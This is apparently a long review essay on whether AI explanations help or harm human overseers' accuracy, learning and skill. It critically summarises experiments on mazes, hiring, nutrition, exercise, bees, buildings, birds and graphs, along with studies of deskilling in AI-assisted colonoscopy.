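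The next two studies changed the explanation. Some participants got the path as a long written list of directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people who got it accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighting, and did no better than people with no explanation. In another version, the highlighting turned blue after the path crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when its error is obvious.

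In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the fifth, people gave up more pay to have the explanation when the maze was harder or the path was easier to read.

These studies give the verifiability argument about as much support as maze experiments can. The researchers deliberately made the explanations "perfect", so that a right answer always came with a valid path and a wrong one always came with a visible flaw. Real explanations are seldom this reliable. The same team had registered two earlier studies in which people answered questions from Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted, but stopped both early because the effect didn't look large. They think the reading was too easy, since people could skim for the answer, but mazes are still the only task on which the team showed the effect.

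Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite. In their experiment with 200 people, explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder. On the hardest ones, explanations may even have increased overreliance. But these explanations listed the features the AI had used, which exposes a mistake only to someone who already has a good idea of the answer. With a path drawn through a maze, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. The two results are therefore compatible. Explanations become more valuable as tasks get harder if the AI's answer stays easy to check, but otherwise they become useless or harmful.

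### A hiring task in which people knew more than the AI

Overseers often have information that the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation for 752 online participants. The participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each candidate would be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI, a Google Gemini model, had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The experimenters told them that the AI did not have it.

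Participants made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. The others also read either one paragraph of reasoning or a longer text with three reasons. Nobody learned between rounds whether they had been right.

Once participants had the personality rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent with the short version and 81.7 per cent with the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of this difference arose because the reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when the AI had as much information as they did.

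In the researchers' example, the AI rejects a candidate with low education and middling experience because a past candidate with the same experience and much better education didn't get the job either. Participants could confirm this precedent, but it is a weak reason because the two visible ratings don't determine who gets the job. The same ten past decisions include two candidates with identical ratings, only one of whom was hired. Confirming the AI's reason therefore didn't verify its answer, which is the kind of verification Fok and Weld's theory is about.

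The experiment is probably better evidence about persuasive summaries than about reasoning as such. Chen, Gao and Liang note that a model's raw reasoning contains inconsistencies and signs of doubt, which might make a reader cautious. But they shortened it by prompting for reasons that supported the final decision, or for a clear and unambiguous conclusion, which would tend to remove the doubts. Commercial chatbots often show shortened reasoning too, so the result is still relevant to what people read.

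### The ten studies that gave people the answers

Participants in the hiring experiment had no way to find out that the AI's reasons were misleading them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was a general problem. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they recorded which of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave people a chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten gave outcome feedback, meaning they told participants the correct answer, usually after every case.

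The re-analysis uses the same g as before, so a positive g means the pair beat the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues fitted many statistical models with different assumptions about, for example, whether journals prefer to publish successes. They then averaged the models' results, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better. The table shows the averages with their 95 per cent credible intervals.

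| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only conditions with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.30 means that the pair scores three points above the better of the two alone, and −0.31 means about three points below. The interval for explanations without feedback lies entirely below zero, so these pairs very probably did worse than the better of the two alone. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so these pairs could have done somewhat worse or clearly better. There is stronger evidence that the two effects differ than that either is well above zero. The estimated gap is 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97 per cent probability that feedback goes with better results. In conditions without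 explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, but the comparison is between studies, and studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. When the researchers added each of the meta-analysis's other factors to their model, the direction of the effect held every time. This gives limited reassurance because the favourable estimate rests on 24 results from very few studies. According to their supplement, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations.

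One of those four is the study by Bansal and colleagues. Its human-AI pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, which raises the average, but they did equally well without explanations. Bansal and colleagues had also chosen material on which people and the AI were evenly matched, which made it easier for each to correct the other.

In another study, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and told them after each choice whether it was correct. Those who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's prediction. Four of the 100 people with explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with ten of the 100 without them.

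These two experiments assigned people at random to see explanations or not, and gave everyone feedback. Neither showed a benefit from explanations, so the best-controlled evidence in the re-analysis doesn't support its most interesting conclusion, that explanations become useful once people get feedback. Perhaps 50 cases were too few for people to learn much, or the explanations were no good for checking answers.

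*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), by Daehwan Ahn and colleagues, reports two experiments outside the 74 that varied feedback directly. The researchers measured how far people moved their own predictions towards the AI's. Feedback reliably increased this movement, while explanations had a smaller effect that depended on how it was calculated. But moving towards the AI is only an improvement when the AI is more accurate than the person, so this measure alone can't show that people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

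Berger and colleagues looked for learning within three studies that had published results case by case. People learned about the AI, following a better-performing one more closely as the experiment went on, provided they had informative signals to learn from. The pooled scores can't show whether people also got better at the task itself, because they contain no unaided post-test.

Feedback is also much harder to arrange at work than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and an insurance reviewer who approves a fraudulent claim may never find out. Her employer can have her practise on old claims with known outcomes, as the researchers in Allegheny County proposed for child welfare staff, but the explanations are then part of a training course.

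## Nutrition and exercise advice: what people still know when the AI is gone

Someone who reads an AI's explanation while making one decision might remember it and use it in the next. An insurer's reviewers would then learn by working through claims with explanations on the screen, without separate training. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on nutrition that looked for this kind of learning, each with a post-test taken without AI help.

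### Choosing between two meals

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, in random order. The first question on a fact was the pre-test, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third was the post-test.

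Every participant went through three conditions, each with different facts. In one, they were told only whether their answer was correct. In another, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. In the last, they had help from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant and got no feedback. The instructions described the assistant as usually but not always right, although it was in fact always right.

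The experiments differed only in the form of the AI's help. In the first, people saw a recommendation and the reason for it before they chose. In the second, they chose first, then saw the recommendation and reason and could change their choice. In the third, they saw the reason but no recommendation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as normalised change, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. If the score goes up, this is (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test), so someone who improves from 50 to 67 per cent scores 0.34. If the score goes down, the denominator is the pre-test score instead. The table shows the average for each condition.

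| Form of AI help | People | Learning with AI help | Learning with feedback and explanation | Learning with feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.325 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.121 | 0.354 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.138 |

People gave better answers while they could see any of the three forms of help. But in the first two experiments, people learned no more from the AI than from hearing "correct" or "not quite". They learned about as much from the explanation alone as from feedback with an explanation. A repeat of the third experiment with about 300 new people gave the same pattern.

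The facts were equally true in all three experiments, so their truth can't explain the difference. Gajos and Mamykina think people learned when they saw only the explanation because they had to work out the answer themselves. Someone who reads only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates has to work out which meal that favours, while someone who sees a recommendation can follow it without thinking about the reason. The idea came from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map without turn-by-turn arrows found their way as well as people who had the arrows, and learned more about the area.

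This mechanism is still a hypothesis, because the researchers measured how much people learned, not how hard they thought. A questionnaire about whether people enjoy demanding thinking gives it some support. People who enjoy it learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.388 vs. 0.255), but the two groups learned about equally from feedback.

The second experiment is harder to explain, because people had already worked out their own answer when they read the AI's reason, as had people in the feedback condition, who learned much more. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may take feedback on a task more seriously than optional advice from an AI, or that they accepted or rejected the recommendation without taking in the reason. Asking people to answer first had reduced overreliance in earlier research, so a design can apparently make people rely less on the AI without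 teaching them anything about the task.

The comparison between the first and third experiments is indirect because no experiment included both forms of AI help. Most people in the first were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid online workers. But the repeat used only volunteers, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the difference. The short time between lesson and test is a more serious limitation. Paid participants typically finished the whole experiment in six minutes, so the results don't show what anyone remembered a week later.

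Other evidence also suggests that it matters who works out the answer. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, but that is a modest success, because a teaching tool should do more than leave students no worse off than ordinary practice.

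### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Many overseers have the job of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so hiding it doesn't suit them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Most AI explanations list only what favours the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons the AI's choice is better than a particular alternative. In this study, the alternative was the wrong answer that a person would probably give.

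Their participants picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One of these was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor and group activities. The system produced its explanation in four steps:

1. A model based on an exercise scientist's rankings scores each exercise for Natalie. The score is a weighted sum of how well the exercise matches her fitness, her goals and her preferences. Pilates comes out best.
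2. A second model uses the same features but takes its weights from choices that laypeople made without help. It predicts that many people would pick resistance training.
3. The system compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights: difference = (weight × match for pilates) − (weight × match for resistance training). A positive result favours pilates and a negative one favours resistance training. Features with a difference of zero drop out.
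4. GPT-4, a language model, turns the remaining differences into prose and adds everyday facts that a reader may need.

In Natalie's explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, and she wants both. The one-sided version also includes the points that pilates is gentle enough for her and that people usually do it indoors and in groups. Those points are true, but they don't show someone about to choose resistance training what they had overlooked.

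The analysis covered 628 online participants. They did five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone as a post-test. The AI was wrong in four of the 14. The post-test scores below are adjusted for how people did on the first five cases.

| Help in the middle 14 cases | Unaided post-test | Assisted accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% | – |
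| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted mistake | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who read about the predicted mistake did significantly better on the post-test than people who read one-sided explanations, and the two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help. The post-test score was 47 per cent with the predicted mistake and 41 per cent with a contrast to a randomly chosen exercise, a difference that was only marginally significant. The evidence for predicting the mistake, rather than naming any alternative, is therefore weaker than the evidence for giving a contrast at all.

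The group given one-sided explanations scored seven points higher than the group without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One-sided explanations may still have taught people something, since the confidence interval for the effect ran from almost zero to fairly large. Comparisons with the group without AI are also less trustworthy because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent only from the groups with AI help, which probably made those groups look somewhat better. This doesn't affect the comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations, since the same rule applied to both.

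Learning about exercise did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes. In the four cases where the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. Contrastive explanations did not narrow this gap. One likely reason is that the AI's wrong suggestions were the exercises laypeople tend to choose, and the alternative in the explanation was also wrong. The explanation could be correct about why the first was better than the second without mentioning the right answer.

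How competent people felt was also unrelated to how much they had improved, so an employer can't rely on employees' own reports to find out whether an AI tool is training them.

Contrast alone can't explain why these participants learned and those in the first nutrition experiment did not, because the nutrition explanations also implicitly contrasted the only two meals on offer. Repetition may partly explain the difference. Each nutrition fact came up once with AI help, whereas every exercise case involved weighing the same few things, such as goals against preferences, and people practised this 14 times.

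### Three species of bee

Repetition was not enough in an experiment on identifying wild bees. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 online workers to sort photographs of bees into three easily confused species. Each person sorted ten photographs alone, then ten with AI help, then ten more alone.

All six groups of 200 saw the AI's predicted species in the middle round. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the AI's confidence. Two groups got image patches showing visual features, marked green if relevant to the prediction and red if not. The last two groups got three similar photographs from the AI's training data.

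Accuracy rose in the middle round and then returned to roughly its original level in all six groups. The explanations didn't noticeably improve accuracy even while people could see them, but they did affect how often people agreed with the AI's mistakes. People who saw only the prediction agreed 47 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the confidence score agreed 52 per cent of the time. The figures were 48 and 45 per cent with patches, but 63 and 69 per cent with similar photographs. A photograph of a look-alike bee is persuasive, and someone who can't tell the species apart can't know that it shows the wrong one.

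This null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Every group had AI help in the middle round, so the study can't show how people would have done in the last round after practising alone. Chiaburu and colleagues mention that participants may have been tired by the last round, which could have hidden a small gain. People also earned six cents per set of tasks, which gave them little reason to study the explanations.

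Feedback probably doesn't account for the different results for bees and exercise, since neither experiment seems to have told people whether they were right in the middle round. The explanations differed much more. The bee *Andrena fulva* has orange fur on both its thorax and its abdomen, while *Andrena bicolor* has an orange thorax and a shiny brown abdomen. A person who reads that rule can apply it to the next picture. The patches and look-alikes left people to work out the rule themselves, and they could finish the task without doing so because the AI had already named the species.

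People do not always need a rule in words, however. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a pair of experiments on cancer diagnosis, some novices practised reading lung scans with an AI that showed only where a nodule was and how likely it was to be malignant. They did better on later unaided cases than novices who had practised without AI. The researchers compare this to the way a machine learning system learns from labelled examples. Perhaps the location helped because it showed people where to look, which the name of a bee species does not.

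The lung study suggests that fuller AI help also reduces the errors people share. Novices who had this help early in their practice made far fewer errors in common than novices without AI. Those given only locations and probabilities also improved individually, but their shared errors fell less. This matters when several overseers check the same output, because people who all make the same mistake can't correct one another.

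### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

All these experiments were short, but overseers may use the same tool for years. *Verification Learning Theory* cites a study in which people's unaided accuracy at judging new claims fell over four weeks, even though talking to an AI had improved their judgements at the time. That study had no comparison group. Better-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel.

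*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen but gives no reasons, so the study is about repeated help with single decisions, not explanations. Doctors still did some examinations without AI, depending on the date. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

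Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less attentive without it. But other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls,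 as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

Deskilling alone does not easily explain another figure in the study. During the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points on average. If doctors had only become less attentive when the AI was off, their rate with it on should have been above 28.4 per cent. The shortfall could be due to chance, to an AI that helped less than usual, or to different patients and busier clinics, which would have lowered the unaided rate too.

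Later studies have not confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
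| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The part of their gain that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept is probably not real. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and they were among those with the lowest detection rates at the start. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent interval 0.79 to 1.34). The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but the doctors showed no lasting gain or loss, although the interval is wide enough to include a modest change in either direction.

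The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the Polish finding.

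Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. A published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes how reassuring this is. It points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without the AI as with it, and suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the usual measure of skill would miss the most important loss, because an examination counts as a success if the doctor finds any adenoma, however small.

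### The form of the help and the truth of the reasons

The nutrition experiments give the clearest evidence on what makes people learn. People were given true reasons throughout, but whether they learned depended on what they had to do with those reasons. In the exercise experiment, the choice of true reasons also mattered. A short explanation of a likely mistake worked better than a full list of points in the AI's favour.

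But nobody in these experiments made the reasons false on purpose, so the experiments can't show that truth is unimportant. The closest test is the exercise experiment, where 4 of the AI's 14 recommendations were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues designed the explanations to contain only true facts even when the recommendation was wrong, and the lead researcher's check found only occasional mix-ups about indoor and outdoor preferences. The wrong recommendations halved people's accuracy on those cases, yet people with the AI still did better on the post-test than those without it. That makes sense, because the fact that pilates improves flexibility is useful for the next client even if pilates was the wrong choice for this one. The experiment had no group with an AI that was always right, so we can't tell how much the wrong recommendations reduced learning.

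False facts could be much worse for learning than wrong recommendations. Suppose the Meal Assistant had told people that avocados contain hardly any fat. Someone who also saw a recommendation might have followed it and soon forgotten the reason. But someone shown only the reason would have had to use it to choose a meal, and so would probably have remembered it, as people did with the true facts. Gajos and Mamykina leave open how well their explanation-only design works when the AI makes errors. Buçinca and colleagues warn that designs that help people learn could also spread misinformation, and recommend showing explanations only when the model is confident in both its answer and its reasoning. This would help only to the extent that the model is more confident in true facts than in false ones. Measuring how much people learn from false facts requires experiments with planted errors.

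## Right answers with wrong explanations: buildings and birds

An AI system can give the right answer and a wrong reason for it. The insurer's system might flag a claim that is fraudulent but cite an invoice date unrelated to the fraud. A reviewer who follows the flag makes the right decision about this claim, but she may learn something false and apply it to the next one. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, created this situation with planted errors, mistakes put into explanations on purpose. They measured how the same wrong explanations affected people while the explanations were visible and after they were removed.

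Their 160 online participants sorted photographs of buildings into three styles that share some features and are easy to confuse. Everyone first read a short description of each style. Art Nouveau has curving, asymmetrical lines inspired by nature. Art Deco has angular vertical lines that end in a series of steps. Georgian buildings are strictly symmetrical, with a fanlight (a small window) above the door.

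The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of four groups, which got no AI help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a correct explanation, or the answer with a wrong explanation. Participants then classified six images alone as a pre-test, twelve with whatever help their group received, and six more alone as a post-test. They could click a button to see the descriptions again during the middle twelve.

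OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the answers and explanations. The researchers made sure that every answer was right. To get the wrong explanations, they told the model to classify the building and then justify its answer misleadingly, using things that were really in the picture.

### Three ways for an explanation to be wrong

Spitzer and colleagues separate three properties of an explanation, partly following Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*:

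- Coherence: the features it mentions fit the answer that the AI gave.
- Factual correctness: those features really do belong to the building's true style.
- Pertinence: the features are actually in the picture.

Suppose the AI correctly labels a building Art Nouveau and explains that the facade has strong vertical lines ending in steps. If the lines are there, the explanation is pertinent. But such lines are a sign of Art Deco, so the explanation is both incoherent and factually incorrect. All the wrong explanations in the experiment were meant to have this combination. Because the AI always named the true style, an explanation that didn't fit the AI's answer couldn't fit the true style either. The experiment therefore can't show whether incoherence or factual error does more harm.

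These wrong explanations are harder to catch because they are pertinent. Someone who checks the facade for vertical lines will find them, but has to know or look up what Art Nouveau looks like to tell that they are a bad reason. The precedents in the hiring experiment had the same weakness.

### Results with and without the AI

| Help with the middle 12 images | Assisted accuracy | Unaided post-test | Improvement on pre-test (points) | Score for describing the styles |
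|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 11.2 | 54.6% |

(The group without AI had no help, so its "assisted accuracy" is just its score on the same stage of the experiment. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent.)

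Because the AI was never wrong, anyone who made a mistake with its help had rejected a right answer. On average, people did this for 0.9 of the 12 images with correct explanations, 1.5 with no explanation and 1.7 with wrong ones. The difference between wrong and correct explanations was significant (p = .021), but the difference between wrong explanations and none was not (p = .293). So correct explanations helped people accept right answers, while wrong ones did not and may have led a few people to reject them.

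Other experiments have found similar harm from wrong explanations of correct advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 images with an AI's help, and did worse when its answer was right but its explanation contained a lot of incorrect information. Cabitza and colleagues used logic puzzles, and describe an "XAI halo effect" in which misleading explanations of correct advice influenced people so much that they didn't check the advice.

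Spitzer and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that wrong explanations would lower people's ability to do the task alone, which they call procedural knowledge. On the post-test, the group given wrong explanations scored 9.2 points below the group given correct ones, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .085). The group given wrong explanations scored only 2.1 points below the group that saw answers without explanations (p = .356).

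In the journal article, the researchers conclude that the data don't support this hypothesis. In their 2024 preprint, also called *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues reported the same scores but wrote "we find support for hypothesis 1", because they relied on the uncorrected p-value of .043. They changed this conclusion for the journal but kept the abstract's claim of "impaired procedural knowledge". Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat that claim in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, citing the buildings experiment as finding that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task independently.

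The pre-test weakens that claim further. Subtracting each group's improvement from its post-test score shows that the group with correct explanations began at about 59 per cent and the group with wrong ones at about 52. The difference was probably luck, since the four groups didn't differ significantly at the start (p = .498). But nearly seven of the 9.2 points separating the two groups on the post-test were there before anyone had read an explanation. The head start may also explain some of the gap in assisted accuracy, because people who know the styles better have less reason to reject a right answer.

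People shown wrong explanations improved by only 2.5 points less than people shown correct ones. That estimate is very imprecise because the test had just six images, each worth 17 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 points less improvement to 12 points more. The experiment gives no good evidence that wrong explanations hurt learning, but it doesn't show that they were harmless either.

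Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell when the AI's help ended, and fell most for people who had read wrong explanations. In their statistical model, the fall exceeded that of the group without AI by 13.1 points with wrong explanations, 12.9 with answers alone and 10.4 with correct explanations, so wrong explanations were practically no worse than no explanations. The fall doesn't show that people lost knowledge, since anyone who had been copying the AI would drop back to their own level without it.

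Participants' written descriptions of the styles provide somewhat better evidence of harm. After the post-test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness, in good agreement with two human raters. People who had read wrong explanations got the lowest scores, significantly below those who had seen only answers (p = .046). Their scores were not significantly below those of the group with correct explanations (p = .104) or the group without AI (p = .241), so the results don't show that wrong explanations left people understanding less than if they had never used the AI.

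People who had seen only the answers wrote the best descriptions, but people who had read correct explanations did almost as well. It may have helped the answers-only group that they had only the researchers' own descriptions and twelve labelled buildings to remember.

Describing the styles badly can matter even when people sort the buildings correctly. Someone with a false idea of Art Deco might do well on typical buildings but fail on an unusual one, and they would pass the false idea on to anyone they trained. The post-test had no unusual case like the dying child in the tetracycline example, because the researchers had picked images that clearly showed the features of each style.

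### Why people learned anyway

People who read wrong explanations improved by 14 points more than people without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .061). They probably learned from the answers. The group that saw only answers improved as much as the group that also read correct explanations, so neither kind of explanation measurably improved learning.

The group without AI had the same descriptions and practised on the same number of images, but didn't improve. So descriptions and practice weren't enough without right answers, though the descriptions may have made the answers more useful. Someone who sees a building labelled Georgian can look for the symmetry she read about and find it. If the explanation then mentions curving lines, she has a reason to ignore it because it conflicts with the description. People with wrong explanations rated the task as more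 demanding than people with correct ones did (33.6 vs. 28.3 per cent of the maximum), perhaps because they noticed such conflicts.

People learned nothing measurable from the AI's answers in the bee experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, but some of those answers were wrong, whereas every building had the right label. Participants in the building experiment also earned four pence for each correct classification, which gave them more reason to pay attention.

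The planted errors may have done little damage partly because they were inconsistent. An explanation for a Georgian building could include features of Art Deco one time and of Art Nouveau the next, and it is hard to learn a false rule from errors that keep changing. If the explanations had always described fanlights as typical of Art Deco, more people might have believed it. Real models make consistent errors, as with the fake hotel reviews from Chicago.

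Spitzer and colleagues kept the AI's answers right so that they could attribute any effect to the explanations. This also limits what the experiment can show about teaching, because it did not test wrong explanations that support wrong answers. For example, an AI might label a Georgian building Art Deco and cite Art Deco features that the building doesn't have.

For the insurer, the result suggests that wrong explanations harm learning less when the learner is also given the right answers, as she would be when practising on old claims. A reviewer deciding a new claim lacks this protection because she doesn't have the right answer.

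### Birds, with wrong answers as well

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) had earlier combined right and wrong answers with right and wrong explanations. They recruited 136 people, partly through birding and conservation groups, and used a short identification test to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84 per cent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 per cent.

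Each person then identified twelve birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and half of the explanations in each group of six were correct. For some people, the explanation was a sentence about the bird's appearance, such as the colour of its belly and head. For others, it was three similar photographs from the AI's training data. The researchers took the errors from the output of an existing system rather than planting them.

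An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues later called this kind of explanation coherent. For example, when the AI named the wrong species, a correct set of photographs showed three birds of that wrong species.

Experts who read sentences scored 48 per cent alone and 57 with the AI. Those who saw photographs went from 46 to 55. Both groups finished above the AI's own score of 50 per cent. Non-experts went from 6 per cent to 46 with sentences, and from 8 to 43 with photographs. They evidently got most of their right answers from the AI, so they couldn't do much better than it did.

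Non-experts did worse when the explanations were wrong. They scored 49 per cent with correct explanations, whether sentences or photographs. With wrong explanations, they scored 43 per cent if these were sentences and 37 per cent if they were photographs.

The experts' results with photographs are more surprising. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time if the photographs were wrong, but only 29 per cent of the time if the photographs were correct. Three matching photographs of the wrong bird made the AI's mistake persuasive. Wrong sets often mixed species, which probably warned the experts that something was wrong.

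When the AI was right, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer less often if the photographs explaining it were wrong, by 26 percentage points (p = .01). The gap for experts was 16 points, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = .10). Neither effect was clear when the explanations were sentences.

A flawed reason in these explanations did not reliably indicate a wrong answer, whereas the maze experiments were designed so that it would. If a system's explanations become more coherent but its answers don't become more accurate, its mistakes could even be harder to catch.

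Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the explanations were. Some used words such as "definitely", some used "might be", and some were neutral. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people took good advice or resisted bad advice, but each person saw only four explanations in each tone, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. When asked which tone they would prefer, 31 of the 136 people gave answers about the AI's confidence, and many of these wanted a firm tone only when the AI was sure. That preference seems sensible, but tentative wording won't necessarily make people check the advice more carefully.

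A companion paper, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), warns that non-experts who use such a system to learn could pick up false information about a species. Morrison and colleagues had no post-test to check this. The buildings experiment had one, but its AI was always right, so the concern remains unresolved for systems that also get the species wrong.

### Explanations that are partly correct

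The explanations of buildings and birds were either right or wrong, but real explanations are often only partly right. Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were, using graphs that nobody had any prior knowledge of.

Each graph showed a line that wandered up and down at random. The researchers added a peak to the line if the graph belonged to class A, or a valley if it belonged to class B. The random peaks and valleys were about as large as the added ones, so people could hardly tell which one mattered. A coloured highlight marked the part of the line that a simulated AI had supposedly used to classify the graph. For one group, the highlight was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right place by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

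The 200 participants predicted which class the AI would choose. They made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 more without feedback as a test. The highlight stayed on the screen in both stages, so the test measured whether people had learned to use the explanations to predict the AI, not whether they could predict it without them.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions in the test | People who could name the rule |
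|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at full overlap. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the interval included both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, since accuracy hardly fell further below 70 per cent.

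A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and people at 70 per cent overlap were already close to that, so their scores would not be expected to fall much further. Above 70 per cent overlap, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and then by 8.1 as overlap decreased, which looks more like a steady decline than a threshold. This evidence does not justify assuming that an explanation which is 85 per cent correct is good enough.

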